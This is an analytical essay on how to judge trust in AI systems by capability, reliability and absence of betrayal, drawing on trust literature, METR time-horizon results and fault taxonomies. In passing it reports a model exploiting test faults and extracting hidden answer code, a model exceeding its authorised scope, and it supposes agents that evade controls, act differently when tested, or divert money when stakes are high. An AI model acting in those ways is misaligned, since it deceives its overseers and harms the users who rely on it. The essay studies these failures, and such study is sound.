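Researchers have divided trust in several other ways, partly because they had different trustees in mind. Mayer and colleagues, who were writing about people, use ability (skills within a particular domain), benevolence (wanting to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable). Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), adapted these to machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They use performance (what the automation does), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended). Onora O'Neill lists competence, honesty and reliability. Manzini and colleagues use only competence and alignment, where alignment means that the assistant fits the user's values and interests.

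| List | Can it do the task? | Will it do so consistently? | Will it act against the trustor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues: ability, benevolence, integrity | Ability | Integrity, in part | Benevolence and integrity |
| Lee and See: performance, process, purpose | Performance | Performance | Purpose |
| O'Neill: competence, honesty, reliability | Competence | Reliability | Honesty, in part |
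| Manzini and colleagues: competence, alignment | Competence | No separate heading | Alignment |

Researchers disagree about how consistency relates to the other grounds of trust. Aneil Mishra had earlier listed reliability as a separate ground. Mayer and colleagues treat a lack of it as damage to a person's integrity, whereas Lee and See count it as part of performance, together with ability. Both choices make sense for the trustees they had in mind. We start to doubt a colleague's principles if he keeps failing to do what he said he would, but the operator of a pump controller that keeps failing sees only poor performance. Neither approach works well for the erratic assistant, because it has no principles to doubt, and knowing only that it performs poorly would not help the traveller decide whether to check its dates or replace it.

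Process is not in the table because it seems to be a reason for making the assumptions rather than another assumption. Lee and See say that people infer one level from another, for example how a machine works from what it does, and what its designers intended from how it works. An operator who understands an algorithm has grounds for expecting it to cope with today's conditions, and she then relies on it to cope.

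Purpose is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Lee and See say that operators who know what the designers intended will tend to trust the automation to achieve those goals. That works where operator and designer want the same thing, as they presumably do with an autopilot. The problem with the sponsored assistant is that it achieves its designers' goal, which differs from the traveller's. Honesty is also an incomplete safeguard, since an assistant could steer the traveller towards a sponsored hotel without telling her anything false.

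The concept of alignment covers the sponsored assistant, but it also covers some accidents. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant whose developers fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular use) on a Reddit forum where people without medical training discuss their complaints. Its advice is convincing but unsafe. They call this accidental misalignment. Under the three-part division, it is a lack of capability, because nothing selected the advice for the harm it would do. Their classification is useful in that both assistants fail to serve the patient. But better training data might fix the medical assistant, whereas the sponsored one already does what its developers want.

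Their account identifies who has to meet the conditions more clearly than the other lists do. A trustworthy assistant must be competent and aligned, which requires developers with the competence to build one and the motives and commitments to do so. Like Ryan, they deny that an AI system can truly betray anyone. Whether or not they are right, the sponsored assistant's user has to ask whether anyone is acting against her, as well as whether the software is.

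### Why not require goodwill?

The third assumption, that the trustee is not deliberately hostile, is much weaker than an assumption of benevolence. Mayer and colleagues illustrate benevolence with a mentor who helps a protégé although nobody requires it and he gets no reward. If we assume only that a trustee is not hostile, we can't count on help that nobody thought to request. A friend who had booked the traveller's trip and then heard about a strike at the airport would ring her, but an assistant that is merely not hostile might do nothing after booking the flight.

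Taken literally, "not hostile" is also too weak a condition. The colleague who lay awake and did not ring was not hostile to the traveller. He just preferred to stay where he was. The sponsored assistant is not hostile to her either. The condition therefore has to rule out both malice and sacrificing her interests for someone else's benefit. It still allows indifference, as long as the indifferent party never chooses to act at her expense.

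Trust based only on a machine's past behavior may also be less durable. Lee and See report that trust is less fragile when it rests on an understanding of the other party's motives than when it rests on reliable performance alone. Someone who believes her friend cares about her can blame a missed call on a bad day, but a user who believes only that her assistant has not acted against her so far has less reason to keep trusting it when something goes wrong.

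Yet the weaker condition suits machines better. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, observe that ability carries over reasonably well from people to AI, but benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily with non-agentive software". If machines cannot have goodwill, requiring it rules out all of them, even a pocket calculator, and doesn't help anyone choose between them. The weaker condition does distinguish between machines. An alarm clock automatically meets it because it cannot select an action for any reason, so its owner only needs to ask how reliably it works. Whether a machine meets the condition becomes a real question as machines choose more of what they do.

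A person can get some of what goodwill provides by describing the task more fully. If the traveller wants to hear about strikes, she can ask the assistant to watch for them, and whether it can do so is a matter of capability. She won't think of everything, but a more capable assistant might be good at noticing what she would have wanted to know, and testers could check this without settling whether it cares about her. She would still be relying on its skill rather than on concern for her, and that skill might fail where a friend's concern would not.

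Another option is to keep benevolence and look for it in the organisation. Singh and Mayer (Mayer helped devise the 1995 model) apply ability, benevolence and integrity to AI together with the organisations that use it, arguing that nobody can judge the system properly in isolation. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) similarly cites research according to which people will see a system as benevolent only if regulation, audits and standards govern how engineers build it. This approach at least looks for goodwill in people who could have it. But the 1995 definition of benevolence excludes the profit motive, and most companies sell their assistants for profit. A company that treats its users well to keep them would not strictly count as benevolent, though the users might be satisfied if it never acted against them.

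Gambetta's definition of trust, which Mayer and colleagues quote, had already allowed for this. He defined trust as the probability that someone will do something "beneficial or at least not detrimental to us".

### A formula for the three assumptions

Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sets out a version of Gambetta's single-number view for machines, with a threshold that the probability of success has to reach. The three assumptions give a way of building that probability up:

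P(success) = (1 − d) × c × r

Here *d* is the chance of deliberate betrayal, *c* is the chance that the machine is capable of the task, and *r* is the chance that it performs reliably, given that it is capable and does not betray anyone. We multiply the chances of no betrayal, capability and reliability because success requires all three, so high values for two of them cannot make up for a very low value for the third.

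Suppose a small firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. For each batch of invoices, take the invented figures *d* = 0.01, *c* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.98. The chance that a batch goes through properly is (1 − *d*) × *c* × *r* = 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.96.

The remaining 4 per cent covers accidents and betrayals. An accident might be a duplicate payment, which costs the firm £100 to sort out. In a betrayal, the agent sends the money somewhere else and chooses how much to send, so we can assume a loss of £10,000. The chance of an accident is 0.99 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or just under 0.03, so the expected loss from accidents is about £3 a batch. The expected loss from betrayal is 0.01 × £10,000, or £100. Betrayals make up about a quarter of the failures but 97 per cent of the expected loss.

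A threshold on the probability of success ignores how much the firm loses when an agent fails. If two agents each succeed 96 per cent of the time, but some of the first agent's failures are betrayals and all of the second's are accidents, the threshold implies that the firm should trust them equally. Yet the expected loss is about £103 a batch with the first agent and £4 with the second.

Making the first agent perfectly reliable (*r* = 1) would save the firm about £2 a batch, while lowering *d* from 0.01 to 0.009 would save about £10. To bring the expected loss from betrayal down to the level of the loss from accidents, *d* would have to fall to about 3 in 10,000.

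Chen reports that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit similarly ranks a trustee's intentions above his competence, because if a person trusts someone's competence but not his intentions, we would probably say that she distrusts him. The payments agent example suggests one reason this ordering might be sensible, but it depends on the size of the losses. If a betrayal cost the firm no more than an accident, the firm should worry more about accidents, because they are about three times as likely.

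### Where the formula fails

The formula is exact only if the agent is equally likely to be capable whether or not it will betray the firm. This is doubtful, since diverting money takes skill. If only a capable agent could do it, the chance that the agent is both capable and loyal would be 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98, rather than the formula's 0.9801. The error is trivial when incompetence and betrayal are both this unlikely.

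It matters more when the firm changes something. Suppose an upgrade raises *c* to 1. If *d* stays the same, this saves the firm about £1 a batch. But if it also makes the agent better at getting round the firm's controls, and *d* rises from 0.01 to 0.011, the expected loss from betrayal rises by £10. Anyone who assumed that changing *c* would leave *d* unchanged would mistake the upgrade for an improvement.

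Dependence on the stakes is worse, because it can make a correct estimate useless. Suppose 99 payments in every 100 are small and the agent never diverts them, but it always diverts the large one. Averaged over all payments, *d* is 0.01, as before. For the large payment, which the firm most needs to think about, *d* is 1 and the chance of success is zero. Accidents can also depend on the size of a payment, if large payments need unusual paperwork, but only an agent that diverts money deliberately can wait for the payment most worth taking.

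Supervision has a similar effect. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who does not trust a colleague but cooperates with him anyway, because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. She can predict that he will behave well, but the reason is the threat of punishment. Likewise, if an accountant has approved every payment so far, the firm may have learned only how the agent behaves when an accountant is checking. Engineers include such conditions in their definition of reliability, which Chen gives as the probability that an item performs a required function under given conditions for a stated time. A value of *d* should also be stated with its conditions.

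The formula also covers only a single occasion. Over twelve monthly batches, the chance that nothing goes wrong is about 62 per cent if capability and loyalty are uncertain again each month. It is about 77 per cent if they are settled once for the whole year and only reliability varies. The monthly figures are the same in both cases, so the firm has to know which case applies.

Finally, the task can get done despite a betrayal. The sponsored assistant does book a hotel, and the traveller may sleep well there and record a success. For *d* to be meaningful in such cases, "success" has to mean that the machine did the task without acting against her, and she may be unable to tell whether it did.

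### Do users judge the components separately?

Recent experiments suggest that users distinguish a machine's competence from its good intentions, but it is less clear that they make any finer distinction. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. On seven-point scales, participants rated it an average of 5.40 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence, which was measured with statements such as "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind". A statistical analysis supported treating these as three separate judgments. On average, participants thought the assistant fairly able and were close to neutral about whether it meant them well.

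Still, participants who found the assistant more intelligent also rated it higher on all three scales, most strongly on ability. Those who found it more like a person rated it higher on benevolence, but not reliably higher on ability or integrity once the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence. Because participants answered all the questions in one survey, these associations do not establish causation, and the study cannot show that anyone mistakenly inferred from the assistant's cleverness or personality that it served their interests. The researchers did randomly vary whether the assistant displayed one function or three and whether it explained its output, but neither change reliably affected any of the trust ratings.

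The study also provides little evidence about reliability in the sense used here, because each participant saw a fixed set of outputs once and had almost no chance to find out whether the assistant was consistent.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) suggests the opposite about benevolence and integrity. Its eleven-item questionnaire covers competence, benevolence and integrity, and groups reliability with integrity. The estimated correlation between people's answers on benevolence and integrity was .966, so the researchers dropped the three-way division and kept two factors, which the questionnaire's designers had called human-like trust and functionality trust. If the grouping is a fair guide, these users hardly distinguished a reliable model from a benevolent one, although the erratic and sponsored assistants show that a model can be one without being the other. The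 two studies used different questions about different systems, so the wording may explain the conflict. Both found that competence was distinct from benevolence.

When researchers ask simply about "trust" in a machine, the answers may mostly reflect its competence. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) covers more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people and language models. The models' competence affected how much people trusted them, while their emotional empathy affected how close people felt to them and how human the models seemed, but had no significant effect on trust. The participants all knew they were dealing with an AI, which may have weakened the effect of a warm manner. Still, if this is how people use the word, a high trust score is poor evidence that they have considered whether the system might be working for somebody else.

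Behaviour is even harder to interpret. Baltes and colleagues criticise software researchers for equating a programmer's trust in an AI assistant with how often she accepts the code it suggests. She might accept it because she is short of time, and many programmers who use these assistants distrust their accuracy. The traveller who takes the sponsored hotel may believe that the assistant chose it to suit her, or she may suspect that the hotel paid to be recommended and be too tired to look for another.

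## How do capability and reliability differ, and how is each tested?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI meant it to be its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt and on all eleven others. The first success showed that the model was capable of the task, and the other eleven helped to show how often it succeeds.

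One success is enough to show capability, provided it wasn't luck or cheating. Luck can explain a correct answer to a yes-or-no question, but it is unlikely to explain a break-in that takes several hours. Reliability is a rate, so measuring it requires a definition of success and a stated range of conditions.

Failures are weaker evidence about capability. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed Zero Energy every time, but it might have succeeded with better instructions or tools. For this reason, AISI described its results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. A capability test should therefore make conditions as favourable as possible, while a reliability test should copy the conditions of use. Zero Energy's conditions were favourable. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that no security team was watching the network and that a technical error gave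 the models extra access at the start. The success rate of twelve out of twelve applies to those conditions, and it might be much lower against a defended company.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure that combines difficulty with a success rate, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually several times less than a person would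 need.

In May 2026, METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which means the model had at least even odds of completing a task that takes a person two working days. Its 80 per cent horizon was only about three hours, or four according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Someone who wanted the model to succeed four times in five would need to give it tasks that a person could finish in a morning.

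Many users would want better odds than that. METR's curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the task's length for a human, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Taking *h* as 16 hours and the 80 per cent horizon as three, *b* is about 0.83, and the curve reaches 99 per cent at a little under four minutes. With an 80 per cent horizon of four hours, it reaches 99 per cent at nearly ten minutes.

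Neither figure is a measurement. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape for such short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs. Still, a model that can complete two days' work half the time may be dependable only for very short jobs.

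METR warns that estimated time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. To locate a model's limit, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it passes, and the best models were failing too few. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured from people doing them.

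METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' (2026) *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites press coverage reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles about every 3.6 months. The trend may be more certain than any single value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent however he treated the human completion times, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

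A 50 per cent horizon also mixes capability with reliability. METR looked at the results of an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate would be 50 per cent, even though it always succeeded or always failed on most of the tasks.

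The difference between capability and reliability matters to someone deciding whether to try again after a failure. If the agent has sometimes succeeded at the task, a second attempt may well work, and is worth making if she can recognise a correct answer. If it has failed six times out of six, she would do better to find another tool.

### A hundred steps

Reliability at each step of a long task can look excellent and still not be enough. Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps in order, each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of completing the task is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

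0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. For the whole task to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.99 per cent of the time.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on assuming that errors are independent. Suppose the agent misreads the instructions in one task out of a hundred, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no other errors. The average error rate per step is still 1 per cent, but 99 tasks in 100 succeed. If every 100-step task instead contained exactly one error, the average would be the same but no task would succeed. We therefore can't infer much about the success of whole tasks from the error rate per step unless we also know how the errors are distributed.

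The calculation also assumes that the agent can't recover from mistakes. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the 100-step task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Recovery seems to be a large part of recent progress. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. But Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's tasks rarely penalize mistakes. An agent can rerun a program that crashed, but the payments agent may not be able to get the money back.

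Independent errors at a constant rate do not seem to fully explain the horizons. If they did, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of just over five hours, but Mythos Preview's was three or four hours. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's results show, so some three-hour tasks are beyond a model that can do many longer ones.

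### A thousand trials without a failure

How much does a clean record prove? If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 trials without a failure is about 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in those trials would be less than 5 per cent. One failure in the thousand would raise the bound to about 0.47 per cent.

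A small sample with no failures can still be compatible with a high failure rate. Twelve successes out of twelve at Zero Energy are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent (the approximation gives 25, but is rough for so few trials). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that in a test of whether models stay within their authorised scope, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. How high Astra's true rate could be depends on the number of trials. No failures in 30 trials would be compatible with a rate of nearly 10 per cent, while none in 3,000 would be compatible with a rate of only up to 0.1 per cent.

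An upper bound on the failure rate may be low enough for one step but too high for a task of 100 steps. An agent that has performed a single step 1,000 times without error might still fail at it 0.3 per cent of the time, and a task of 100 such steps would then succeed only about 74 per cent of the time. To support the 99.99 per cent success rate per step that the longer task requires, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

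The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, that testers notice every failure, and that nobody threw out a bad run or kept testing until the record looked good. Repeating the same problems can easily violate independence. If the 1,000 trials are ten problems repeated 100 times each, and the system always passes or always fails a given problem, the testers have only ten independent trials, and the bound is about 26 per cent.

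The rule depends above all on the trials being a fair sample of the conditions of use. Suppose a program that reads invoices has handled 1,000 printed ones without error, and a firm then uses it on a mixture in which one in twenty is handwritten. The test puts no limit on how often the program fails on handwritten invoices. If it fails on all of them, the overall failure rate could be about 5.3 per cent, nearly eighteen times the rule's bound. Testing fifty handwritten invoices would be far more useful than testing more printed ones, which would barely improve that figure.

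This remedy depends on the testers knowing how the test differs from the job. It would not help with a system that behaves differently because it is being tested.

### From the test to the job

A system's overall success rate can change just because people give it different work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported how often its agents completed research tasks inside the company. An account on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring the training of models and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs them for users. A team that assigned equal numbers of these two tasks would see 52 per cent succeed. If nine tasks in ten were monitoring, the same agents would succeed at about 74 per cent. The agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours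 doubled from 23 to 46 per cent after March, but OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

Naam uses such figures to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. By his calculation, agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from test results are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

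The two kinds of minutes are not the same, though. METR's times come from people new to the project, who are more like freelance contractors than employees, and an expert who knows the code may be much quicker. Naam accepts this but reports an estimate that it explains at most a factor of ten of the gap. The rest presumably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two models that lead its capabilities index.

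Some of that work may need judgment, which makes success harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of METR's newer tasks, which was to design an evaluation of AI models. METR's staff scored the results and considered none of them useful.

People can disagree about whether a model succeeded at a task even when the check is automatic. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, in one case extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's code passed the check, so a tester who counts only passes would record a success, but someone who wanted the problem solved would not. METR concluded that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated these attempts.

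### Can a track record justify belief?

Suppose a radiologist's diagnostic system reports a tumour, and neither she nor anyone else can follow the computation behind the report. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, compare two ways to justify believing such a report. One is transparency, which requires researchers to reveal enough of the system's inner workings for people to understand how it reached its result. The other is computational reliabilism, on which the reliability of the process that produced the result justifies believing it, even though the system is opaque.

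The second answer adapts an older theory of knowledge, in which a person is justified in believing that there is a cup in front of her because her eyesight is reliable, even if she has no idea how vision works. Durán and Pozzi list three kinds of evidence, which they call indicators, that an AI system is reliable. The first is technical robustness, such as whether the system's performance holds up when the data vary. The second is whether the system fits established practice in computer-based science. The third is the social process by which a scientific community comes to accept results. The radiologist could therefore point to the tests, the methods behind the system and the specialists who have examined its findings, without claiming to understand the computation.

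Computational reliabilism requires less than transparency, and it fits how people already use instruments. But it still has the difficulty that reliability depends on conditions. The process that produced the radiologist's report can be described simply as this system, or as this system reading a child's scan from an old machine, and it may be reliable under the first description but unreliable under the second. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and the invoice program has a practical version of it.

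### Strange error

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue in *Learning to Live with Strange Error* that even a correct error rate can mislead. Suppose an oncologist gets 950 judgments in 1,000 right and a medical AI gets 990 right. The oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the AI classifies her as ineligible. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the AI's judgment is not necessarily better justified, even though the AI is right more often, because justification also depends on what kinds of errors each makes.

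The philosopher Paul Humphreys gives the example of a man called Roger, who looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes. Roger is nearly always right, but one of his rare mistakes is to call a cube a hippopotamus. Most people would then doubt whether he knew what cubes were, however good his score. Image classifiers have made mistakes of this kind. In 2014, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Unaltered photographs can cause such errors too.

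Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a strange error by two properties. It results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and it would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. We seldom need to think about strange errors with human experts, because we make mistakes similar to theirs and have a fair idea of what is likely to confuse them. We lack that background knowledge when we interpret a machine's error rate.

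Their oncology case is not the best illustration, because eligibility is a yes-or-no question and they concede that it is unclear whether a mistake on such a question can be radical. If the doctor and the AI err independently, and each is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, the AI will be right in about 84 per cent of their disagreements. It therefore seems sensible to favour the AI unless there is some sign that this patient is unusual. Strange error is a more serious concern when there are hundreds of possible diagnoses and a system might report meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour.

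A reliabilist could reply that this calls for better counting. Testers can record how serious errors are as well as how many occur, much as the firm with the payments agent had to weigh its losses. Computational reliabilism already partly allows for this, since its indicators go beyond error counts and specialists can examine the mistakes themselves. Rathkopf and Heinrichs go further and conclude that nobody can accurately quantify how far an AI system justifies belief. Roger's case doesn't seem to establish that conclusion, because it shows only that a single number leaves something out.

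The other property of strange errors is harder to address, because people can't see what triggers them. A tester who knows that some invoices are handwritten can add handwritten ones to the test. But if an invisible difference between two scanners can cause a misdiagnosis, she may believe that the test matches the hospital when it doesn't. The bound after 1,000 clean trials would then depend on an assumption she can't check by looking. She would at least have some idea which differences matter for a human radiologist.

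Humphreys suggests limiting how strange a model's errors can be, by accepting only models whose answers are always within a set distance of the truth, measured by how similar experts judge the two to be. Rathkopf and Heinrichs find two problems with this. Testers can observe only a sample of inputs, so they can never be certain that a model stays within the limit. The rule could also exclude an accurate model that makes a few bizarre mistakes in favour of one that makes more mistakes of a familiar kind, which might leave patients worse off.

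Their examples come from older image classifiers, so they also don't show how common such errors are in current systems. Equal error rates therefore don't necessarily justify equal trust, but how much less trust a machine deserves depends on the machine and the job.

Differences between human and machine errors can be useful. Two oncologists with the same training may overlook the same thing, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. If the oncologist and the AI err independently, both will be wrong about the same patient in only about 1 in 2,000 cases.

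## What separates a malfunction from a betrayal?

A self-driving taxi takes a passenger to her hotel by a longer route, adding £8 to her fare. Its map may lack a new bridge, or its software may have compared two routes and picked the longer one because it earns more. She loses £8 either way, and a log of the taxi's position would look the same. If the map is at fault, a better map will solve the problem. But software that picks routes to increase the fare could use a better map to find detours she is less likely to notice.

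### When is an act deliberate?

An act against a trustor is deliberate if three things are true of the system that performs it:

1. It represents what the act will lead to, including that this goes against the trustor.
2. It selects the act because of what the act will lead to.
3. It would have acted otherwise if it had expected a different result.

None of this requires the system to be conscious. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has calculated that this forces checkmate three moves later. If an opposing pawn stood on another square and spoiled the checkmate, the program would keep its queen. Hardly anyone thinks the program feels anything, and someone who did would predict the same moves. A reader who believes that only conscious beings can represent things can replace "represents" with "computes an estimate of". A thermostat does not select actions for their results.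 It turns the boiler on when the room is cold, but it has no estimate of what the boiler will do, so it would do the same if someone had disconnected the radiators.

The first condition mentions the trustor because people can be tricked. A bank clerk who gets an email forged in his manager's name may wire money to a fraudster. He chooses the transfer for what it will achieve, but he thinks the bank wants it, so he is not deliberately acting against the bank.

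An act can be a betrayal even if harm is not its aim. The taxi's software gains nothing from making the passenger poorer as such, and the colleague who lay awake knew that the traveller would miss her flight but did not want her to. Butler and Miller (2015), in *Social Risk and the Dimensionality of Intentions*, follow an earlier proposal that a person fully intends a result only if he acts voluntarily, can foresee it and desires it. By that standard, the colleague did not fully intend her to miss the flight. But they mention evidence that people tend to regard the harmful side effects of selfish acts as intentional, and the traveller would probably see it that way.

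The third condition is the easiest to test. An engineer could change the fares so that both routes earn the same, make sure the software has the new fares, and see whether the taxi still takes the long route. If it does, the map is a more likely explanation. The test can mislead if there was a second sufficient reason for the software to choose the long route. For example, if that route also avoids a toll that the company would have to pay, the taxi might keep taking it even though the higher fare alone would have been enough to make it do so before.

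A trained habit can look deliberate when it isn't. Suppose the taxi's makers rewarded its software for income during training, and it learned to turn left at a certain junction because that had brought in more money. If it has no estimate of the fare, it will keep turning left after the fares change. The software is repeating a habit that training selected for raising income, without choosing each turn for that purpose. The passenger still loses money, but the taxi won't adapt when she starts checking the route.

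These conditions describe how an act comes about, but leave open whether a machine that meets them deserves blame. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, hold that betrayal requires both the pursuit of self-interest and an intention to harm, so a robot can disappoint people but not betray them. This definition is too strict even for people. The traveller's colleague did not intend to harm her. Someone who reveals a friend's secret to protect a third person gains nothing by it, yet the friend may well have been right to feel betrayed. Ryan gives a better reason for denying that robots can betray people, which is that robots cannot be responsible for keeping a commitment. Even if Ryan is right, the passenger still needs to know whether her taxi selects routes at her expense.

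### How engineers classify faults

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines engineers' terms for things that go wrong. A system *fails* when its service departs from correct service, an *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error. The paper also defines trust as "accepted dependence", and by that definition the traveller could trust her alarm clock.

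"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" classifies faults from eight viewpoints. Each viewpoint has two options, which allows 256 combinations, but the paper identifies only 31 as likely. Some faults are natural, such as a component that deteriorates. Others result from what people do or fail to do, and these are *malicious* if someone introduced them to cause harm. Non-malicious faults are *non-deliberate* if they come from mistakes the person was unaware of making, and *deliberate* if they come from bad decisions. An engineer who leaves out a safety check to save money, without realising what could follow, has introduced a deliberate, non-malicious fault.

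A "deliberate fault" in an engineer's report is usually not a betrayal. The engineer meant to leave out a check but did not have the resulting harm in mind. Avižienis and colleagues do not divide malicious faults into deliberate and non-deliberate, because the malicious objective makes the distinction unnecessary. They do ask whether a non-malicious fault came from accident or incompetence, and suggest that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide.

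The classification has no obvious place for someone who knows about a danger and accepts it. Suppose the taxi's makers discover that its sensors fail in heavy rain, but sell it anyway to meet a deadline. They don't aim to cause harm, so the fault isn't clearly malicious. Yet Avižienis and colleagues say that people behind deliberate, non-malicious faults didn't realise their decision would cause a fault. The makers did realise this, and by the three conditions they acted deliberately against their passengers.

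The objectives in this classification also belong to people, either those who develop a system or those who interact with it. A machine can carry out someone's malicious objective but does not have one of its own. That was a reasonable way to classify the systems of 2004, though Avižienis and colleagues expected surprises as systems grew too complex to understand, and mentioned the "emergent properties" of HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

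### From a worn part to a lie

If a taxi's brakes fail because a seal has deteriorated, nobody has betrayed the passenger. A garage may have betrayed her if it signed off the brakes without inspecting them, but the betrayal would be the false sign-off, not the brake failure.

Careless design is also not deliberate. If a taxi's makers never thought to test its sensors in heavy rain, the woman it injured has good reason to be angry with them, and perhaps to sue, but they did not choose to accept her injury for the sake of something else, as makers who knew about the rain problem did. The taxi could be identical in both cases, so she would have to read the makers' emails to find out whether they knew.

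A third party can also mislead a machine. Schneier gives the example of small stickers on road signs that fool self-driving cars. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system cannot tell them from legitimate data. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an outside attack usually needs a weakness already in the system, typically one created by someone's honest mistake. The taxi that misreads a sign is in the same position as the bank clerk with the forged email. A stranger who put up the sticker has harmed the passenger but hasn't betrayed her, because she never relied on him. A mechanic employed to maintain the taxi would have betrayed her by doing the same thing.

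For the passenger, such an attack is still more like a betrayal than an accident in one way, because somebody chooses when it happens. An attacker who controlled the small firm's payments agent would presumably wait for a large payment, as a disloyal agent would. The firm should therefore expect larger losses from a hacked agent than from an erratic one, even though the hacked agent is not disloyal.

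When a company builds a product to serve itself at the user's expense, the company is the one that betrays her. Schneier calls services like the sponsored booking assistant "double agents", because people use them as their own agents while they secretly work for their owners. He thinks AI systems' conversational manner will make such arrangements easier to hide. The secrecy matters, because if the taxi displayed both routes and its owner's preference for the more expensive one, the passenger could reasonably be annoyed, but she would not have been deceived about whose interests it served.

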